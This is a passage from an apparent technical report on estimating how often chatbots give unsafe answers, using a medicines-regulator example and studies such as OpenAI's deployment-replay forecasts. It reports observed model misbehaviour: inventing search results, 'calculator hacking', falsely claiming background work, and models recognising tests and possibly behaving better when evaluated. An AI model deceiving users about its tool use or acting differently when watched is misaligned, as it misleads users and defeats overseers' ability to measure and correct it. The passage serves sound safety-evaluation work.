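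The method can also estimate how many attempts it would take to reduce the share of requests that have never failed. If 40% of requests haven't failed after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, reducing the share to 5% takes 100 × (0.40 / 0.05)^(1/0.4), or about 18,000 attempts. With α = 0.5, it takes 6,400. Feng and colleagues tested such predictions in three cases, starting from 200 attempts per request. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are good, but they extend the original 200 attempts by less than a factor of three.

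The prediction may no longer hold if what people ask changes. It also requires the attempts to be independent, and they aren't if the developer suspends accounts that keep repeating a request, because the later attempts never happen.

### Predicting the riskiest of many queries

Users mostly send different requests rather than repeating the same one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of queries (individual inputs to a model) to predict the riskiest query in a much larger set.

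They give each query an elicitation probability *p*, the share of replies that would contain the failure if someone sent the same query over and over. A query with *p* = 1% will usually get a safe reply when a tester sends it once, but it is far riskier than one with *p* = 0.0001%. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate *p* for every test query.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
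3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share) = *a*ψ + *b*, where "share" is the share of test queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* to predict the highest score among *n* queries.

Solving the equation for the predicted score gives

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*,

and the corresponding probability is *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)). (The paper prints the first formula with the sign of *b* reversed.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, such values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel distribution.

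Suppose the regulator tests 1,000 medicines queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the tenth riskiest has 0.1%. For simplicity, the line here goes through just these two points. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log *p* by two-thirds:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (predicted) |
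| 100,000 | 13% (predicted) |
| 1,000,000 | 26% (predicted) |

Jones and colleagues also predict the share of queries above a chosen risk level and the chance of at least one failure when users send *n* queries once each. That chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a failure.

They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written queries for each. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more.

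A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe chatbot.

Estimating a *p* of 0.1% by sampling takes thousands of replies per query, so in most of these tests the researchers instead calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's word probabilities. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities, and this calculation misses replies that give the same advice in different words. In a smaller test that did sample replies, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query's probability would exceed 50%.

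The researchers say their tests covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion conversations a day means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The line also depends on only ten queries, so another random sample could give a noticeably different forecast.

A change in the distribution of queries would be more serious. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and didn't study what happens when they don't. If the regulator collects its queries in summer, few will mention cold remedies. By January, many patients will be combining these remedies with paracetamol, and the line fitted in summer may be much too low. Attackers who change their queries after seeing the chatbot's replies also violate the assumption.

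### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling deliberately produces more failures than usual, then corrects for the excess when estimating the failure rate. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe reply to a certain question once in 10,000 times, and a modified version of the same model does so once in ten. Out of 500 replies from the modified version, about 50 will be unsafe. The modified version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of these, so each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate for the original is (50 × 0.001) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original would contain no failures 95% of the time.

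In practice, different replies have different weights. For *k* replies from the modified version,

estimated probability = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the original's and the modified version's probabilities of giving reply *x*, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to the inputs instead of the model. They estimated how often very small language models would produce a particular word or word fragment from random text. They used more than four billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling worked best, ahead of extrapolating from the model's internal calculations.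 However, if it finds no inputs that cause the rare output, its estimate will probably be zero.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful replies from larger models. They first showed why single replies are misleading. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models and counted the requests that got at least one harmful reply:

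| Model | With one reply per request | With 10,000 replies per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Importance sampling gave similar estimates of each request's risk with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, which can arise with innocent questions, though the researchers used only 20 questions for each.

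The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues left out requests that had produced no harmful replies in 10,000, so the comparison hardly covers risks much below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of about 5 in a trillion.

The method has three further weaknesses. A regulator needs either the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or a developer willing to run the test. The estimate also leaves out any kind of failure that the original model can produce but the modified version can't. Finally, false alarms by the judge can distort the estimate more than usual. If the judge wrongly flags one safe reply that is equally likely from both versions, it counts as a full failure. In the example with 500 replies, that adds 1/500, or 0.2%, to the estimated failure rate, which is 20 times the true rate.

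Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful reply. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the riskiest rewrite. Testing one wording of a question about paracetamol could therefore miss most of the risk.

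They also used estimates for 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they divided the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. That made the test much easier than predicting the risk of requests on new subjects. They studied only single exchanges, and extending the method to conversations would require a model of how users respond.

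### Estimating what nobody has found yet

All these methods need someone to define in advance what counts as a failure. The regulator may also want to know how likely the next conversation is to contain a kind of failure that nobody has seen. The Good-Turing estimate gives this probability, using the number of kinds seen exactly once. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), I. J. Good published it in 1953 and largely credited the idea to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking the Enigma code.

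Suppose the pharmacists sort the failures in the 5,000 medicines conversations into kinds, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next test conversation shows an unseen kind is about

12 / 5,000 = 0.24%,

or roughly one conversation in 417. The kinds seen many times don't enter the formula.

A kind of failure that occurs in a share *p* of conversations has a chance *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) of appearing exactly once in *n* conversations. Dividing by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is the chance that this kind first appears in conversation *n*. Summed over all kinds, this means that the estimate, the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by *n*, equals on average the chance that conversation *n* shows a new kind. The chance for conversation *n* + 1, which the estimate is meant to give, is slightly lower, so the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n* on average.

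A single estimate can be wrong by more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee that, for 5,000 conversations and 95% confidence, allows an error of about 7 percentage points either way. It covers every possible distribution of failures and is too loose to be useful here. A common approximation for large samples gives a standard error of √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) / *n*, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. If six kinds appeared twice, the 95% interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.43%.

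*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applied the estimate to software releases. Earlier work had used it to predict what a program that feeds random inputs to software would find next. If the data instead record the defects real users encountered, the same fraction estimates the chance that the next user meets an undiscovered one. The medicines regulator's 0.24% comes from testers, so it applies to the next test conversation, not the next patient.

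The paper describes the estimate as an upper bound, but this holds only on average. In its simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, 25 user reports gave an average estimate of 29.3%, compared with a true average of 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of individual samples. A regulator who needs a dependable upper limit has to add a margin for sampling error.

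The paper also considers defects hidden behind other defects. Only users who reach the first defect could reach the second, so the second can't affect more users than the first. This is reassuring if the developer releases the software unchanged, but fixing the first defect can expose the second. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 medicines conversations end when the chatbot approves a double dose. After the developer fixes this, those patients might go on to ask about alcohol and get another dangerous answer. Up to 1% of conversations could contain the new failure, about four times the 0.24% estimate, so the regulator should test again after a fix.

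The estimate also depends on how people define a kind of failure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping items by wording leaves paraphrases separate, which raises the number of kinds seen once. Merging different kinds can be a worse mistake. If the pharmacists merged the 12 kinds into six pairs, each merged kind would have appeared twice and the estimate would fall to zero. They should agree on the rule for grouping failures before they start counting.

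A developer who recalculates the estimate every evening and stops testing at the first low figure runs into the same problem as a researcher who repeatedly checks a significance test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

The method works like a series of bets against a claim, for example that at least 1% of conversations would still show a new kind of failure. The stake grows by up to 1% after each conversation with nothing new and almost disappears when a new kind of failure turns up. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so reaching that level is strong evidence against the claim. In this simple version, about 300 conversations in a row with nothing new would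 be enough. The full algorithm spreads the stake over many possible starting points, so it needs a longer run.

On records of AI coding sessions, the method gave tighter limits than a Good-Turing limit corrected for repeated checking. Li and colleagues also extend it to imperfect automated judges and to tests whose mix of tasks differs from the mix after release. The second extension requires the developer to know how the two mixes differ.

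An unknown difference can make the Good-Turing estimate badly wrong. Gaikwad's 75 English requests produced no unsafe replies, so no kind of failure appeared exactly once, and the estimate for the next English request is zero. In the other five languages, the same requests produced unsafe replies 9.3% of the time. If the medicines regulator wants its 0.24% to cover patients who write in Polish, some of the 5,000 conversations must be in Polish.

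## Estimating failures in ordinary use from test results

Human reviewers confirmed failures in 84 of the 5,000 test conversations about medicines, an elicited failure rate of 1.7%. The chatbot probably gives unsafe advice much less often in patients' conversations. In a fifth of the test conversations, testers tried to trick it into giving an unsafe dose, which few patients do, and those conversations contained 66 of the 84 failures.

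### Weighting by real traffic

The regulator chose its mix of plain, persistent and evasive conversations in order to measure each approach, not to imitate the public. To estimate the failure rate in use, it keeps the failure rate for each kind of conversation but replaces its own mix with the mix in real traffic:

failure rate in use = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃,

where each *p* is the failure rate for one kind of conversation in the test, and each *w* is that kind's share of real traffic. Pollsters make the same adjustment when they have interviewed too many pensioners.

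Suppose 97% of real conversations about medicines are plain, 2.9% are persistent and 0.1% are evasive:

| Kind of conversation | Failures in the test | Failure rate | Share of traffic | Contribution to the rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 of 2,000 | 0.1% | 97% | 0.097 points |
| Persistent | 16 of 2,000 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 0.023 points |
| Evasive | 66 of 1,000 | 6.6% | 0.1% | 0.007 points |
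| All | 84 of 5,000 | 1.7% | 100% | 0.127 points |

The estimated failure rate in use is about 0.13%, or one conversation in 800. About three-quarters of that estimate comes from the two plain failures. The estimate would be 0.08% with one plain failure and 0.18% with three.

With only two failures, the regulator can use an exact interval, which excludes only the failure rates that would make a count of two very unlikely. For plain conversations, the interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.36%. If the other two rates are right, the failure rate in ordinary use is between about 0.04% and 0.38%. This range is still too narrow because it treats the 2,000 plain conversations as independent, although each tester held ten of them.

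A regulator who wanted only the most precise estimate of the failure rate in use would instead divide the 5,000 conversations into about 4,580 plain ones, 385 persistent ones and 35 evasive ones. This would reduce the standard error by nearly a third, but 35 evasive conversations would be too few to learn much about how the chatbot handles evasion.

The estimate also depends on the traffic shares, which the regulator can't get from its own test. If the regulator has the legal power to request the totals, the developer could have a model sort a random sample of medicines conversations into the three kinds. But if the model wrongly labels even 1% of the other conversations as evasive, the evasive share will appear to be 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and the estimated failure rate will rise to 0.19%.

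Finally, the weighting assumes that test conversations of each kind are as risky as real ones. In the medicines test they are probably riskier, because the pharmacists wrote the scenarios around known dangers, such as taking two products that both contain paracetamol, while many patients ask about only one product. If one real conversation in ten involves such a danger and the chatbot never fails in the others, the failure rate in use is about 0.013% rather than 0.13%. The regulator should therefore either weight the scenarios by how common they are in real use or describe 0.13% as the rate for conversations like those in its scenarios.

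### Why one conversion factor isn't enough

In this example, elicited failure rates are 13 times as high as failure rates in use, but figures from OpenAI show that the ratio can vary enormously. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives two failure rates for the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. One is for "challenging prompts", which are real users' messages that had made earlier models misbehave, and the other is for ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

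| Disallowed content | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failure rate in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.004% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |

For sexual content, GPT-5.4's failure rate on challenging prompts was about 60 times its rate in ordinary traffic; for violence, it was about 1,200 times. The model failed more often on challenging prompts about violence than on those about sexual content, but in ordinary traffic, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence.

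Williams and colleagues also tried a separate conversion for each category, based on the scores and real failure rates of three earlier models. For harassment, this predicted 48 failures per 100,000 replies, fairly close to the real 63, but for non-violent wrongdoing it predicted 0.7 when the real figure was 11.4. Three models are very few for fitting such a conversion, and a new model may not follow the old pattern.

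### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method for predicting failure rates before release, Deployment Simulation, avoids the need to choose weights because it starts with a random sample of real conversations, in which each kind already has its natural share. It has five steps:

1. Take random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything that came before each one. The conversation up to and including that message is called a prefix.
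2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for each kind, and use its failure rate in the new replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

In the medicines case, a prefix might end with the patient's question about the cold remedy, and the new model would answer only that question. Because the prefix includes the earlier turns, replay could reveal the double-dose failure.

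Sampling individual messages over-represents long conversations. This is appropriate for OpenAI's failure rates, which are per reply, but the medicines regulator would have to correct for it to get a rate per conversation.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Software first removed information that could identify users. The sample came only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about the results of a web search, and used GPT-5 Thinking as the judge.

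### How accurate the forecasts were

Before releasing a model, a developer may mainly want to know whether a given failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with the challenging prompts in 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

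The gap is partly due to the researchers counting ties as errors. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one had failed on any prompt, so there was no prediction. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation would have been right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

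In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that their forecasts of exact rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. One of their best forecasts was for lying about tools, such as inventing a search result. They predicted that this would rise from 65 to 198 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207.

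The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected a large drop, when in fact the rate more than tripled.

To find the cause of the error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. Much of the error remained, so most of it came from differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main difference.

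The researchers had also registered a hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the simplest alternative, assuming that the new model will fail as often as the previous one, but the results didn't support it. Deployment Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average (*p* = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much, so the stronger result for large changes is only partly reassuring.

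### OpenAI's evaluation of its own method

Williams and colleagues all worked at OpenAI and tested the company's method on its own models and private conversations, so nobody outside the company can repeat the study. They did, however, publicly register their forecasts and statistical tests, and they reported that one of their hypotheses failed. In its shorter public summary, OpenAI compares the forecasts with the previous model's rates only for behaviours that changed substantially, where its method did better.

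The forecasts also weren't all made before GPT-5.4's release. The researchers registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, but afterwards they improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the real failure rates the next day, when the new forecasts were already fixed.

After seeing the results, the researchers corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with. The corrections changed the advantage over challenging prompts from clearly significant (*p* = 0.006) to borderline (*p* = 0.047), and the researchers say it no longer counts as confirmation of their hypothesis.

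Preregistration can't fix another weakness of the study, which is that the same judge measured both the forecasts and the real rates, so mistakes common to both could go unnoticed. Suppose the forecast and the real rate are both 20 failures per 100,000 replies, and the judge misses half of the failures in both. The researchers would report both figures as 10, and the forecast would look perfect. Someone would have to check a sample by hand to discover the error, as the medicines regulator does with its own judge. The researchers reused judges that OpenAI had validated earlier, but acknowledge that the judges may still make mistakes.

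### Detecting rare and new failures

OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 conversations, a failure at exactly that rate would appear once on average and would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

The limit for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour was higher, at about 1 in 35,000 conversations. At that rate, the sample of roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations should contain about 20 examples. The researchers assumed that their automated search would always detect a new kind that appeared at least ten times. The search found no new kinds in real conversations with GPT-5.4.

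The only evidence that the search can find a new kind of failure is retrospective. Applied to replayed conversations, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, so the search may still miss subtler failures.

### Whether a model recognises the test

Replay may also reduce the error that arises when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Weighting can't correct this error, because the failure rate in the test will then be too low for every kind of conversation.

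Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed conversations and at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests. The traditional tests were easy to spot because many contained exam-style questions or asked for a file with a name like "solution.py". Some of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

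A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly considered whether it was being tested for alignment (roughly, behaving as its developers intend) in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of tests designed to provoke deception or cheating. On this measure and the others, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

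The traditional tests in this comparison didn't include people playing patients. The evasive conversations may be easier to recognise as tests than the plain questions typed by 200 amateurs, which may look much like real traffic. The medicines regulator could check this by mixing its transcripts with public conversations about health and asking a model to pick out the tests. If the model identifies one approach's tests far more often, the regulator should be especially cautious about using that approach's failure rate to predict real behaviour.

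### What outsiders can do with public conversations

A regulator without access to the developer's logs can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between ChatGPT and users who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

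Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. In about 64% of comparisons between two models, they also correctly predicted which would misbehave less often in real use, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared more models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a chatbot fails in 0.1% of conversations or 0.3%.

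The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with longer tasks and tool use, such as claiming to work in the background. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, but when Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

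Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a set of results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models with invented scenarios, and the two rankings of these 11 almost matched. They acknowledge that their judge may have been "marking its own homework" when it assessed OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

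In the medicines case, WildChat could also help the regulator estimate the shares of plain, persistent and evasive conversations. If 1% of WildChat's conversations concern medicines, the regulator would have about 10,000 to sort and replay. At a failure rate of 0.13%, about 13 would fail, compared with the two plain failures that dominate the current estimate.

However, people who know that researchers will publish their chats may avoid asking about their health. The forecasts also came from models running with OpenAI's full set of safeguards. An outsider who connects to the model through a programming interface may not get the same filters and hidden instructions as a patient using the app.

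### Uses that testers didn't anticipate

Weighting can't account for a kind of conversation that nobody tested, because there is no failure rate to weight. Suppose 1% of real medicines conversations are of a kind missing from the test, and the chatbot fails in 10% of them. The failure rate in use would be about 0.23% instead of 0.13%.

In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much testers had left out. They studied 87 people working in higher education who built 214 chatbots in an online course. Students, teachers and staff later used 36 of these chatbots. The researchers could read both the builders' test conversations and the users' 902 conversations.

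They listed what users tried to do with each chatbot and checked whether its builder had tried the same thing. The builders had tested 91% of the routine uses the chatbots were meant for, but only 6 of the 23 adversarial ones (26%), such as getting the chatbot to write an assignment or hand over an answer. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 13% and 46%.

Giving answers away accounted for 38% of failures with real users but only 4% of failures in the builders' tests. In 92% of the cases where a chatbot gave answers away to real users, its builder had told it not to give direct answers. Builders had usually not tried to get the chatbot to break this rule.

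Chatbots that their builders had tested more didn't fail less often. This is weak evidence against testing in general, since it covers only 36 chatbots and builders may have tested the more difficult ones more. A better explanation may be that the builders mostly repeated routine questions.

These builders weren't professional red-teamers, who could well make the opposite mistake by neglecting ordinary requests. Xiao and colleagues suggest choosing adversarial tests from the records of earlier users. The medicines regulator could do the same with complaints, calls to poisons lines and public conversations before it writes its scenarios.

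### How social media companies measure prevalence

Social media companies already sample ordinary use and publish the results. Facebook (2019) compared its measure, prevalence, to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company samples views of content, has people label the content, and calculates the share of views in which the content broke its rules. A post seen by a million people therefore counts far more than one seen by ten. YouTube's "violative view rate", described in Google's *Transparency Report*, works much the same way.

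Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that content breaking Facebook's rules on nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07–0.08% of views in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Over the same period, the figure for violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to real-world events. The medicines regulator might see a similar rise in a bad flu season even if the chatbot stayed the same.

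Other changes came from how the rates were measured. The figure for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attribute the apparent rise to better training of reviewers and changes in how they worked. YouTube's rate increased slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its rules on gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. When a developer changes its judge or its rules, it should apply both the old and new versions to the same sample so that readers can see how much of any change in the rate is due to the new version.

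The companies also have to deal with rare violations and mistaken labels. Meta says in *prevalence metric*, a page on its method, that it publishes only an upper limit on the prevalence of violations that people see very rarely. To reduce labeling mistakes, two people may label the same item, with a third settling disagreements.

User complaints are no substitute for sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system for estimating prevalence daily, and finds only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports. Complaints are likely to be a poor measure of unsafe answers about medicines too, because a patient who believes such an answer has no reason to complain.

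The prevalence figures in that paper are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to judge how safe the platform is. Publishing figures isn't enough on its own either, because the companies collect the data and set the rules. Outside assessors reviewed Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that the figures fairly followed the criteria Meta had specified, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). That conclusion doesn't show that the criteria are good.

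A chatbot developer could publish a similar figure every quarter for conversations about medicines. Labelling conversations would be harder than labelling posts because reviewers would have to read the earlier turns, and more sensitive because the conversations are private.

### What replay leaves out

Replay shows how a new model responds to what people asked its predecessor, but people may use the new model differently. If it became good at reading photographs of medicine packets, patients would send more of them, and the replay would miss these because Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files. Use also changes from week to week. The researchers found that failure rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than they differed between one model and the next. They suggest using the most recent conversations, which would help with gradual changes but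 not with a new feature.

People who misuse a chatbot also adapt to its replies. Suppose the old model refused to discuss a double dose even in fiction, and the user gave up. The new model might agree to write the story, and the user would then ask for exact quantities. The replay stops after the new model's first reply, so it would not include that request.

For the same reason, replay can miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. A chatbot might agree a little more with each reply to a patient who believes that doctors are lying about a medicine. In a replay, the earlier replies come from the old model, so the new model's own replies can't gradually lead to a dangerous one. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary. Even a simulation of the whole conversation would need a realistic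 model of how the patient reacts.

Some harm develops over several conversations. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, recommend red-teaming to find failures and field testing to determine how common they are in regular use. Their field tests would follow people over days or weeks and could draw on NIST's field tests in the ARIA pilot. A field test of the medicines chatbot could show whether patients gradually stop checking its answers with a pharmacist.

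Realistic replay is difficult when a chatbot uses outside tools. If the new model searches for a cold remedy's ingredients, the replay has to return a plausible web page. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues worked on this problem with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding assistant, and had another model imitate the assistant's tools. A judge then compared a real record with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model more information, such as the original session and the code, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

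### When to use red-teaming, replay or monitoring

Red-teaming is the best of the three methods for finding dangerous failures that are rare in ordinary traffic, and for testing against people who adapt their tactics. The 1,000 evasive conversations add almost nothing to the estimated failure rate in ordinary use, but they show that about one evasion attempt in 15 succeeds. The regulator would need about a million real conversations about medicines to find 1,000 evasive ones.

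Replay is most useful shortly before a release, when the developer wants to know whether common failures will become more or less frequent. The developer of the medicines chatbot could replay 100,000 recent conversations about medicines with the new version. The developer should also replay them with the current version, whose real failure rate it can measure, to check that the replay software is accurate. Human testers can then concentrate on new features and on areas where the new version behaves very differently.

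Once the chatbot is in public use, the most direct method is to monitor a random sample of conversations. If the true rate is 0.13%, a sample of 50,000 medicines conversations would contain about 65 failures, and the 95% margin of error would be about 0.03 percentage points. Pharmacists would need 2,000 hours to read them all. A model judge with the error rates assumed earlier would flag about 310 conversations, which the pharmacists could read in about 12 hours. They would confirm about 58 failures and divide that number by the judge's detection rate of 90% to estimate the total in the sample.

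The regulator can then compare this result with its own estimate. If monitoring found a rate of 0.02%, the most likely explanation would be that the scenarios were harder than most patients' questions. A rate of 0.5% would be more worrying, because it would suggest that patients were asking about something the testers had missed. The pharmacists could read the confirmed failures to find out what it was.

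## Using a measured failure rate in a regulatory decision

The medicines regulator estimates that 1.7% of its test conversations contain a failure, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. If the limit is 2%, the test does not establish whether the chatbot complies, because the true rate could be above or below the limit. The regulator still has to decide whether the chatbot may keep answering questions about medicines, and the same interval can lead to either decision.

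### Setting a limit by severity

Recommending one tablet too many is less serious than telling someone who has already taken an overdose to take more. The regulator could therefore set an overall limit and add stricter ones for the more dangerous failures:

| Failure | Limit | Clean conversations needed to show that the rate is below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any dose above the daily maximum | 2% | 150 |
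| At least twice the daily maximum | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| More paracetamol for someone who has already taken an overdose | 0.01% | 30,000 |

The last column assumes the conversations are independent, so the real numbers would be higher. A test of 5,000 conversations can't show that the most dangerous failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000. For that failure, the regulator could investigate every confirmed case and use automated tests to look for more.

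The regulator can choose the limits by working backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. In the running example, the elicited failure rate was about 13 times the failure rate in use, so a limit of 2% in the test corresponds to about 0.15% in use. With 10 million conversations about medicines a day, that is 15,000 unsafe answers a day. If one in 1,000 of these put a patient in hospital, the limit would allow 15 such cases a day, and a regulator who found that unacceptable would need a lower limit. Both conversion factors are uncertain, but the calculation gives a rough estimate of the harm a limit would allow.

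### Who bears the risk of a wrong verdict

If the developer has to prove compliance, the whole interval must be below 2%. The upper end is 2.5%, so the chatbot doesn't pass. If the regulator has to prove a breach, the whole interval must be above 2%. The lower end is 0.9%, so the chatbot stays on the market. A simpler rule compares only the estimate of 1.7% with the limit, and the chatbot passes.

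The choice of rule determines which mistakes are more likely. With 5,000 conversations, the design effect of 3.4 assumed earlier and a judge whose error rates are known, a chatbot would pass about this often:

| True failure rate | Developer must prove compliance | Estimate must be below 2% | Regulator must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
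| 1.5% | 28% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 5% | 50% | 99% |
| 3% | Under 1% | 3% | 50% |
| 4% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 4% |

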